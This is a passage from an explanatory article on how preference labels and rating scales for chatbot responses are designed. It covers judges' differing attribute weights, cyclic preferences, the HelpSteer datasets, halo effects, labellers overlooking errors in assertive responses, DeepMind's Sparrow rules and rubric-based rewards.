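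For one pair of responses about home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which was better. Yet all 19 found the same response more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. Across the collection, when two of these judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues also selected cases in which two judges both gave clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of those cases.

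The researchers then estimated each judge's implicit weights from its overall choices. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from either half of the data, so the differences between judges were not just noise. A small test with seven people had similar results. On 21 response pairs that the models had disagreed about, two people gave the same overall answer 58% of the time and the same attribute answer 93% of the time.

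Those 21 pairs were hand-picked, and despite the high averages, the models often disagreed about the facts. When two models chose different winners, they agreed only 64% of the time on which response was more factually accurate, compared with 92% on which was more harmful. Different weights explain part of the disagreement on overall questions, but judges also judge the same qualities differently, especially when checking the answer requires knowledge.

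### How the weights decide the ranking

A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Three responses to the same prompt have scores from 1 to 3 on correctness, completeness and clarity. The last two columns give each response's total for a labeller who cares most about correctness and for one who cares most about completeness.

| Response | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
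|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

On the narrow questions, the responses rank A, B, C for correctness; C, A, B for completeness; and B, C, A for clarity. The two labellers agree on every score in the table, but on the overall question one ranks the responses A, B, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. With equal weights, all three responses tie at 2.

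A single label reveals very little about the weights behind it. Response A scores two points higher than C on correctness and one point lower on each of the other attributes, so A wins whenever correctness has more than a third of the total weight. A developer who sees only that the labeller chose A can't tell whether the weight on correctness was 0.35 or 0.95.

Pooling the two labellers' answers produces a ranking that neither holds. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree on A versus C and on B versus C. If each labels every pair once, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.76 for A, 0 for C and −0.76 for B, which gives the order A, C, B. The model also predicts that A beats C 68% of the time, although the labellers are evenly divided.

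The attributes in the example conflict as much as possible. Real attributes often go together, since a model that gives correct answers also tends to give complete ones. When *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* ranked models on each attribute separately, the rankings mostly resembled the overall one. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1 always took the top three places, but their order depended on the attribute and the dataset.

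Among strong models, the weights can decide which one ranks first. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate 1,000 users choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model for the average user, but a different model was best for 53% of the simulated users. An overall leaderboard based on the same tastes would rank Gemini first without showing that most users would be better off with another model.

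### Choices that go in a circle

A labeller doesn't have to add anything up. A simpler method is to pick whichever response wins on the most attributes. With the three responses above, the results are:

- A beats B, on correctness and completeness.
- B beats C, on correctness and clarity.
- C beats A, on completeness and clarity.

These choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. Such preferences are called intransitive, which means the labeller prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C.

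A Bradley-Terry model has to give each response a single score, so it can't reproduce the cycle. Let the three score gaps be d₁ = r(A) − r(B), d₂ = r(B) − r(C) and d₃ = r(C) − r(A). However the scores are set, the gaps add up to zero. The average loss over the three labels is

loss = [log(1 + exp(−d₁)) + log(1 + exp(−d₂)) + log(1 + exp(−d₃))] / 3

The function log(1 + exp(−d)) is convex (its graph curves upwards), so its average over the three gaps is never lower than its value at the average gap. The average gap here is zero, so the loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero and the responses have equal scores. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C give an average loss of 0.92, scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 give 0.75, and equal scores give 0.69.

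The trained model then predicts a 50% chance for each pair, even if the labeller would answer the same way every time. It would learn the same scores from a labeller who guessed at random or thought the responses equally good.

Some people do choose in cycles like this. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth. Like responses A, B and C, each of the three partners ranked first on one attribute, second on another and last on the third. Students saw only two partners at a time and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them, or 27%, chose in a cycle.

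May's explanation was that these students had picked the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. Critics replied that some students may have been indifferent and picked at random because they had to pick someone. But random choices would produce cycles in both directions equally often, and all 17 students' choices cycled in the direction May's explanation predicts.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) studied another rule that leads to cycles. A labeller might put accuracy first but treat a difference of one factual error as too small to matter, and in that case pick the clearer response. If response A is the clearest and has three errors, B is the next clearest and has two, and C is the least clear and has one, this labeller prefers A to B and B to C, because each pair differs by only one error. But the labeller also prefers C to A, because a difference of two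 errors is large enough to count.

To look for this pattern, Tversky offered people five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble had a chance one twenty-fourth higher than the one before and a prize 25 cents lower. Participants saw the chance as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, eight showed signs of the pattern in a screening session. Those eight then compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

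Six of the eight participants had cyclic preferences, and for five of them the cycles were statistically significant. One participant chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but only 15% of the time when choosing between the two gambles at the ends of the range.

Tversky also had students choose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky screened 36 students and tested the 15 who seemed to ignore small differences in intellectual ability. Of the sets of three applicants they compared, 30.7% produced a cycle, compared with the 19.9% expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes waver. None of the students had realised that their preferences were cyclic, and a few denied it.

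The same work explains when cycles can arise. Suppose that a labeller compares two responses attribute by attribute, decides how much each difference is worth, and adds up the results:

A wins if φ₁(difference in correctness) + φ₂(difference in completeness) + φ₃(difference in clarity) > 0

If each φ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the rule is equivalent to comparing two weighted totals, and cycles are impossible. Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, this is the only version of the rule that always avoids cycles. A labeller who counts one big difference for more than two differences half its size will therefore have cyclic preferences over some set of responses. Choosing the response that wins on the most attributes is an extreme case, in which every difference counts the same regardless of size.

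Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, reran Tversky's gambles with hundreds of participants and found that very few repeated a cyclic pattern when they faced the same choices a second time. Showing the chances as pie charts without numbers raised the figure only slightly. They also object that Tversky's screening had selected the most intransitive people, but Tversky wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could occur at all, and he could still test that with a screened sample.

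Gambles with two clearly displayed attributes are also very different from chatbot responses, so these experiments don't show how often a labeller's preferences form a cycle. But pooled labels can contain a cycle even when every labeller is consistent, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez show with an example. Suppose one labeller looks only at correctness, another only at completeness and a third only at clarity. Each has a clear ranking of A, B and C. Their pooled labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one, and the reward model again gives all three responses the same score.

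### Why developers still ask the overall question

The strength of an overall question is that labellers can respond to qualities nobody thought to list. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarisation task in which labellers were told only to ensure accuracy. They preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original, which were accurate, and the model learned to copy. People usually want more from a summary than a selection of sentences, and a labeller free to consider the whole summary could have marked it down for copying.

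The drawback is that some unlisted influences are ones the developer doesn't want. In PRISM, a few features that the survey didn't mention, such as length and formatting, explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the measures designed for the seven listed attributes. Those features may partly reflect quality that the list missed, but raters probably also just like long answers with headings.

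An overall question is also quick to answer. Hosking and colleagues paid labellers £0.30 to give overall scores to a pair of texts and £0.60 to check a pair for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour for both tasks. At those rates, a fixed budget covers twice as many pairs if labellers give only overall scores. But the error-checkers answered a list of questions and also gave an overall score, so each additional answer cost little. The better choice depends on whether the developer needs more pairs or more information about each pair.

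Finally, people adjust their weights to the request, which a fixed formula can't do. In describing its later work on summaries, OpenAI notes that the right balance between brevity and coverage depends on what the summary is for. In estimates from Arena, accuracy mattered less for the kinds of prompt where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. In estimates from PRISM, refusals and disclaimers counted less against a response when the topic was controversial. For example, someone may accept a chatbot's refusal to take sides on abortion but not its refusal to give a pancake recipe.

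These adjustments are only useful if the labeller makes them as the user would. Arena's users judge answers to their own questions, but Hosking and colleagues' labellers had to imagine that they had sent the prompt. A labeller who isn't selling the product may care less than a shopkeeper about whether its description gets the measurements right.

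## Rating several attributes of the same response

An overall rating doesn't show how the labeller weighed the response's attributes. A developer can make this weighing easier to see by having one labeller score each response on several scales, such as correctness and clarity, as well as on overall quality. NVIDIA has published a series of datasets built this way, called HelpSteer, whose format has changed with each version.

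### Five scales

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 American labellers score responses from 0 to 4 on five scales.

| Scale | A score of 0 means | A score of 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of the request | Fully matches the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or doesn't attempt the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
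| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and self-consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language a child can follow | Language of a lawyer, scientist or other expert |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Long and wordy for what the user asked |

Complexity and verbosity scores describe a response but don't measure its quality, so a 4 isn't better than a 2. Verbosity also depends on the request, so two responses of the same length can get different scores.

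In one worked example given to labellers, the user wants a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response only copies the passage's opening sentence. The response gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. The copied sentence is accurate, but the correctness scale also covers completeness and whether the response does the task, so helpfulness and correctness overlap by definition.

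Prospective labellers had to pass an English assessment, take a training course and score 35 sample responses as a test. Each response then went to one labeller, who scored it without comparing it with others. Wang and colleagues chose this method partly because it scales better. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments, while scoring them takes eight. The dataset has 37,120 scored responses, with up to four for each prompt.

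### Why NVIDIA changed the format

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five scales but had at least three labellers score each response, because early experiments suggested that agreement between labellers was crucial for training. If the three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more labellers scored the response. The researchers also cut the responses per prompt from four to two to reduce the mental load. Labellers scored the two responses consecutively, which should lead them to leave a suitably large gap between the scores when one is much better.

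HelpSteer2 contains 21,362 scored responses, which remained after about half of all the annotations were discarded. A reward model trained on them scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score a good response above a bad one. The same base model trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1%. The number of labellers can't explain all of the improvement, since the prompts were also new and stronger models had written the responses.

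Scoring responses together may also have made the scores more like comparisons. *Poolwise* (2026) calculates the share of variation in human scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For helpfulness, the share was 24% in HelpSteer and 2% in HelpSteer2. If some prompts are harder than others, both responses to a hard prompt should tend to score low, but in HelpSteer2 the two helpfulness scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). Perhaps labellers marked one response up and the other down. But all of HelpSteer's responses came from a single model, which would also make its responses to the same prompt more alike.

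Later in 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues) released direct comparisons of the same response pairs. Labellers had first scored both responses on the five scales, then chosen one as slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues wanted matching data to test whether reward models learn better from scores or from comparisons. In early experiments, they had derived comparisons from the differences between scores, with lacklustre results. They suspected that the scale was too coarse, since two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is better. The data fits this explanation, as labellers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

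On data with both kinds of label, the best model trained on scores and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons performed about equally well (93.0% and 92.7% on RewardBench). Training first on helpfulness scores and then on comparisons raised the result to 93.7%.

The 2025 version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), moves further towards comparisons. It contains comparisons for 40,476 pairs of responses, with three to five labellers per pair and specialists for science, code and languages other than English. Under the guidelines, labellers still score each response on the five scales, but the labels described and released are comparisons, each with a reason of one or two sentences. A companion dataset, described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues), contains written feedback and edits for open-ended tasks, where answers can't simply be checked.

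### How closely the scales move together

This table shows how each scale correlates with helpfulness in the two HelpSteer versions built on scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

| Scale | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
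| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness score adds little information to the correctness score. The two share 89% of their variation, calculated by squaring their correlation. In the first HelpSteer, they shared 73%, and using the other three scales alongside correctness to predict helpfulness raised the share of variation explained by less than half a percentage point.

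Wang and colleagues attribute the changes to the stronger models. Nearly all the responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so coherence rarely distinguishes a good response from a bad one, and correctness does so more often. Coherence scores are also noisy, which weakens any correlation with them. *Poolwise* puts the reliability of a single labeller at 0.26 for coherence and 0.62 for helpfulness.

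They also conclude from the correlation of 0.06 that verbosity had less influence on labellers. That doesn't follow, because extra length can improve one response and spoil another, and these effects can cancel out in a correlation. Wang and colleagues found that 46.5% of the reasons labellers wrote for their comparisons of HelpSteer2 responses contained a word about length or detail.

Whether the extra scales help in training depends on how the developer uses them. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scores did slightly better on RewardBench than one trained on all five scales (93.0% against 92.4%). But the first HelpSteer was used for SteerLM, a different method that trains the language model to write responses with requested scores. With SteerLM, leaving out any one of the five scales lowered the model's grade on a test of general helpfulness from 7.54 out of 10 to between 6.92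 and 7.17. The scales also gave users some control over responses, since requesting more verbosity increased the average length from 422 characters to 1,125.

### The halo effect

A labeller who likes a response may give it high scores on every attribute. This is the halo effect, the influence of a general impression on ratings of separate attributes. If the effect is strong, ratings on five attributes provide little more information than one overall rating.

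High correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. HelpSteer2 includes responses from models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger models probably write responses that are both more accurate and clearer. Even an objective labeller would then give correlated scores.

A simple model shows why the scores can't settle the matter:

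score on an attribute = actual quality on that attribute + general impression

Suppose accuracy and clarity are unrelated across a set of responses, and each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Suppose also that the labeller's general impression has a variance of 0.5, is unrelated to either quality and adds to both scores. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33. A labeller with no general impression would produce the same correlation if accuracy and clarity really were correlated at 0.33.

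HelpSteer2's figures suggest that some of the correlation comes from the labellers. After filtering, two labellers' helpfulness scores for the same response had an agreement of 0.79, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. By the standard formula for averages, the mean score of three labellers should correlate with the mean of another three at about (3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. But helpfulness correlates at 0.94 with correctness as scored by the same people. On this rough calculation, labellers' helpfulness scores match their own correctness scores slightly better than they would match other labellers' helpfulness scores.

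When labellers misjudge a response, they tend to err in the same direction on correctness and helpfulness. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a missed factual error, which makes a response seem more correct and more helpful than it is. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change one attribute while keeping another the same.

### Responses shown with the wrong prompt

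Hosking and colleagues included a test to catch inattentive labellers. In some pairs, one response answered the prompt on the screen, and the other was the same model's response to a different prompt. The misplaced responses are irrelevant to the prompt on the screen, but since the same model wrote both, they should on average contain as many true statements as the others.

The labellers checking for errors had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The instructions specified that correct but irrelevant information should fail on relevance and pass on factuality.

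| Kind of error | Should the wrong prompt matter? | Did labellers mark it more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance; misrepresenting the request | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition; refusal | No | No |
| Factual errors; self-contradiction | No | Yes |

Hosking and colleagues suspect that labellers quickly formed a bad opinion of the misplaced response and assumed it was more likely to contain errors. But a general bad impression should also have led them to mark repetition more often, and it didn't. Perhaps impressions matter most when the answer is harder to check, since labellers can see repetition by reading the response but have to look elsewhere to verify a fact.

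Some labellers may instead have misunderstood the question. For example, if the request was for a description of a tent and the response describes a kettle, a labeller who thinks the response is about the tent will mark "Holds 1.7 litres" as a factual error, even though it is true of the kettle. That labeller would be mistaken about what the text refers to, not influenced by a general impression of the response. Either way, the factuality ratings reflected something other than factuality, despite a warning in the instructions.

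### Assertive text

In a subtler test than using responses to the wrong prompt, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of ordinary responses. They gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 responses, including some written with no special instruction. Separate groups of labellers rated overall quality, checked for errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

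Tone might change how many errors a response really contains, so the researchers also checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error. These are the percentages of responses with an error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: labellers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: labellers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
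| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Of the three tones, the researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive responses and the fewest in the cautious ones, partly because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The labellers marked the fewest errors in the assertive responses and the most in the cautious ones. A reward model trained on the labellers' marks would learn to associate an assertive tone with accuracy, when in these responses it was associated with more errors.

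Complex language hid factual errors much less than assertive language did. Labellers also overlooked repetition in assertive responses. They marked it in 1.2% of those responses, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Repetition is easy to see, so the difficulty of checking can't explain everything labellers missed.

The researchers' percentages come from at most 60 responses per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight responses. The researchers also don't describe their own checks as strictly unbiased. The labellers' percentages come from many more responses, and the labellers were still about three times as likely to mark a factual error in a cautious response as in an assertive one.

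Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had one of 0.53. Different people rated quality and assertiveness, so the 0.68 correlation can't come from individual labellers trying to make their own answers consistent. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether assertiveness makes a response seem better or good responses come across as assertive. Their wording may have increased the correlation, because labellers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive.

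The cautious instruction also made some responses worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. A labeller who gives this answer a low score is responding to its content as well as its tone.

Some evidence suggests that RLHF makes the problem worse. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the two models also differ in other ways.

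### Which question comes first

When one form contains several questions, the answer to one can influence the next. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, and use it to explain why their error-checkers' overall scores tracked the listed errors more closely than the other group's. But the error-checkers also looked up facts, and some must have found mistakes that the other group never noticed. No group gave the overall score first and checked for errors afterwards, so the experiment can't separate the effect of question order from that of the extra work.

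NVIDIA moved helpfulness from first in the list of attributes in its 2023 guidelines to last in its 2025 guidelines, which call it "Helpfulness/Overall" and define it as a score that takes the other four scales into account. Labellers then compare the two responses, and the strength of their preference has to fit the helpfulness scores. For example, "much better" requires a difference of at least two points.

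When a form asks for several ratings of the same response, consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the difference in helpfulness scores correlates at 0.90 with the strength of preference, but someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the lower-rated one.

A strong halo effect would also make people who prefer different responses disagree about the attributes. The seven people in the study by Cao and colleagues agreed far more on attributes than on overall choices, which suggests that their overall preferences did not determine their attribute answers. But the study's 55 attribute comparisons, across 23 hand-picked pairs, are too few to rule out a moderate halo effect or to estimate how much question order matters.

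### AI graders

Developers can also have a language model rate responses on these scales. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains GPT-4's scores for the helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following of four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues describe how other developers have averaged the four scores to choose the preferred response. If a model writes all its scores in one reply, a high early score can raise the later ones, because the model generates each score based partly on those it has already written.

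An AI grader that compares two responses may also favour the one it reads first or the one it reads last. If this bias is strong, the grader picks the same response on every attribute, and its attribute answers become far more correlated than people's. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The human labellers of HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second response only 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, and some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality.

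Cao and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They asked the AI judges about each attribute separately, showed the responses in both orders, and used an answer only if the judge picked the same response both times. This took 182.7 million requests. They also left two judges out of their main comparison because of severe position bias.

Judges that chose different winners agreed on attributes 86% of the time, compared with 92% for judges that chose the same winner. If the overall verdict had determined the attribute answers, judges with different winners would have disagreed on almost all of them. The six-point gap could reflect a small halo effect, but it could also arise because judges that see the attributes differently choose different winners.

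### Ways to reduce the halo effect

Having different labellers score different attributes prevents one person's opinion of a response from affecting all of its scores. Hosking and colleagues did this for their main groups, and barred anyone who had checked for errors from also rating overall quality or assertiveness. But this method can't remove the effect of an impression that all the labellers share. In their study, labellers who had never rated assertiveness still missed factual errors in assertive responses.

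Using separate labellers for each attribute also takes more work, because more people have to read each response. With three labellers per response, HelpSteer2 needed about 64,000 readings. A separate group of three for each of the five scales would have needed about 320,000.

A cheaper option is to have the same labellers score all the responses for one attribute, such as correctness, and then go through them again for the next, such as coherence. By the second pass, they may have forgotten what they thought of each response. Separate requests are more thorough for AI judges, because the judge starts afresh each time. The evidence for people is weaker. Hosking and colleagues told labellers to judge each kind of error separately but kept all the questions on one form, and the labellers still marked more factual errors in the misplaced responses. Their experiment doesn't show whether separate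 passes would have helped.

Hosking and colleagues' most direct recommendation is to train labellers. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and a knowledgeable group of labellers. They expect this to reduce the problem only partly, and did not test it.

NVIDIA's work on HelpSteer2 suggests that getting labellers to agree is not enough to keep their ratings of different attributes distinct. NVIDIA clarified difficult cases with its contractor, removed unreliable labellers and kept the three scores that agreed most. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71, and to 0.79 after a final round of filtering, but the scores for helpfulness and correctness were still nearly interchangeable. Labellers who agree are using the scale in the same way, but they could all be giving assertive responses too much credit.

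The assertiveness results suggest a more specific remedy, giving labellers the time and tools to check facts. The 2025 HelpSteer guidelines allow labellers to use a search engine and require a written explanation of each helpfulness score. But Hosking and colleagues also told their labellers to look facts up, and the labellers still marked far fewer errors than the researchers found. A developer could find out how much checking happens by planting known errors in some responses, with half of those responses written in an assertive tone and half in a cautious one.

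## Yes-or-no questions about specific rules and criteria

With the narrowest rating questions, a labeller decides only whether a response breaks one stated rule or meets one stated criterion. For example, the labeller says whether the response offers legal advice instead of rating its harmlessness. This removes most of the judgment involved in scoring correctness from 0 to 4, where the labeller has to decide how much each mistake matters. Whoever writes the rules and criteria then has to think of everything that matters.

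### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind tried this with Sparrow, a chatbot that used Google Search to help answer factual questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues divided the goals of helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness into 23 rules.

| Group | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes | No stereotypes; no microaggressions |
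| Hate and harassment | No threats; no sexual aggression; no attacks on someone's identity; no insults; no other hateful or harassing language |
| Posing as a person | Don't pretend to have a body; don't build a relationship with the user; don't claim opinions or feelings; don't pretend to have a human identity |
| Misinformation | Say only plausible things; don't make assumptions about the user; don't claim to act in the real world; no medical advice; no legal advice; no financial advice; no conspiracy theories |
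| Helpfulness | Make sense; stay on topic; address the user's queries; don't repeat yourself unnecessarily |
| General harm | Say nothing that could be considered harmful |

Labellers did two separate tasks. In one, each labeller received a single rule and tried to make the model break it in conversation. The labeller then judged whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers reduced these answers to yes or no and discarded the "unsure" ones. In the other, labellers saw an unfinished conversation with several possible next responses, most often four, and picked the best. DeepMind used the answers to this overall question as its measure of helpfulness.

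The researchers trained a preference model on the overall choices and a rule model on the rule judgments. The rule model received a conversation, the text of one rule and the question of whether Sparrow had followed it, and answered yes or no. Because the input stated the question explicitly, one model could handle all the rules. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the preference score with the average of the rule scores.

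When labellers tried to make the finished model break one of 18 rules (all except the helpfulness rules and the general one), they succeeded in 8% of conversations. They also preferred its responses to those of models that DeepMind had only prompted. Both questions contributed to these results. A version trained only on the overall choices was much more popular than the prompted model but broke the rules more often.

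Even after training, Sparrow did no better than the prompted models on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on some of these rules to protect labellers' well-being, and Sparrow often found web pages that supported a medical answer or even a stereotype. Many of the people choosing the best response had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly rewarded responses that broke a rule.

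### One general rule or many specific ones

Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules were worth the effort by collecting 1,078 conversations with a prompted model. In half of them, labellers tried to make the model break one specific harm rule. In the other half, they tried to make it break the general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples in the instructions. Other labellers then judged every conversation against all the rules.

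Labellers with a specific rule were better at finding violations of it. For example, those with the general rule seldom thought of asking the model for financial advice, although this was on their list. Labellers also agreed with each other more about specific rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 for whether it broke the general one.

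The researchers also trained two classifiers to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. One judged each rule separately, and the other labelled the conversation safe or unsafe. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The classifiers also differed in design, which may explain some of the gap. Both were trained on answers to the specific questions, so the comparison supports keeping those answers separate but doesn't show that specific questions produce better answers.

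### Marking errors inside a response

A rule judgment covers a whole conversation, and doesn't record which sentence broke the rule. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had labellers highlight the errors themselves. The model's task was to answer a factual question using passages of text, and labellers looked for three kinds of error:

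- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, judged for each part of a sentence
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, judged for each sentence
- missing information, judged for the whole response

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind. In their example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence wrongly says that boiling takes longer, and its second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. Both sentences get 0.3 for relevance, but the first gets -0.5 for factuality and the second gets 0.5. A single overall score wouldn't show where the mistake is.

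For comparison, the same labellers also answered an overall question about pairs of responses. Labellers took about six minutes per question either to mark the errors in one response or to compare all six pairs among four responses. They agreed more on each kind of error than on the comparisons, although they rarely highlighted exactly the same words.

The model trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on overall comparisons, and its answers were more complete. On overall quality, labellers preferred it for 61 of 200 test questions, preferred the other model for 49 and called the remaining 90 ties. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the model trained on overall comparisons still didn't win on the question it was trained for. Its reward model predicted only 57.2% of labellers' choices, while the reward model for missing information predicted 70.9%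 of comparisons of completeness.

Precise feedback can also help without reinforcement learning. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) reports that a model revised answers better when it received specific descriptions of their errors than when it received a general request to improve them.

### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation. More recent projects use a new list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric or checklist, and an AI judge usually grades the responses against it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, explains their appeal for open-ended tasks, where a computer can't check the response against a correct answer.

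An influential example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points and is marked as met or not met by the response.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists for training. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The two essential criteria on its list are applying the correct formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. A less important criterion is explaining why the patient shouldn't get the full calculated dose at once. Writing the list takes medical expertise, but a grader who knows no medicine can check whether the response recommends 150 milliequivalents.

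In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. They used an AI judge to supply the reward and varied the information it received from one training run to the next.

| What the AI judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
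| A list that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A list that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A list that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A good list clearly helped, and the model-written list worked about as well as the physicians' list when the model could consult a reference answer while writing it. But HealthBench also grades responses against lists, so the test favours a model trained with them. A separate experiment on a multiple-choice science exam provides more independent evidence. Training with lists improved accuracy on that exam by up to 7% relative to training with a plain overall score.

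In all three experiments with lists in the table, the judge read the whole list and then gave one overall score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. Grading each item separately and adding up the results worked less well overall. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than lists written for each prompt.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes grading every checklist item separately. To create the checklists, the researchers collected responses of varying quality to 130,000 real user requests and had a large model list the ways a response could fail. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the checklist questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The model then scored each item from 0 to 100, with help from a program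 when code could check the item exactly.

The researchers used the scores to choose the better of two responses and trained a smaller model on those choices. They repeated the training with the same AI judge but no checklist, and with Skywork, an existing reward model. The first three tests in the table measure whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare its general responses with another model's.

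| Test | Before training | AI judge, no checklist | AI judge with checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

The comparison between the two AI-judge columns is the most informative because both use the same judge. Without a checklist, training made the model worse on every test, sometimes only slightly. With a checklist, training improved the model on every test. In the translation example, the judge without a checklist gave full marks to both a correct answer and nonsense in several languages. With the checklist, it scored them 95 and 0. The program that checked for Spanish passed both, so even an item that sounds easy to check can be scored incorrectly.

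Skywork beat the checklists on AlpacaEval and roughly matched them on Arena-Hard. Checklists help most when the user's request already lists requirements, and less in open-ended conversation, where overall preferences can reflect qualities that aren't on the checklist.

### How often people agree about a criterion

Rubrics are of little use if experts can't agree on whether a response meets them. HealthBench collected 60,896 grades from physicians on 34 shared criteria. Other researchers use these grades to check AI judges. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a sample of them to validate a grader for Google's AI-written medical summaries.

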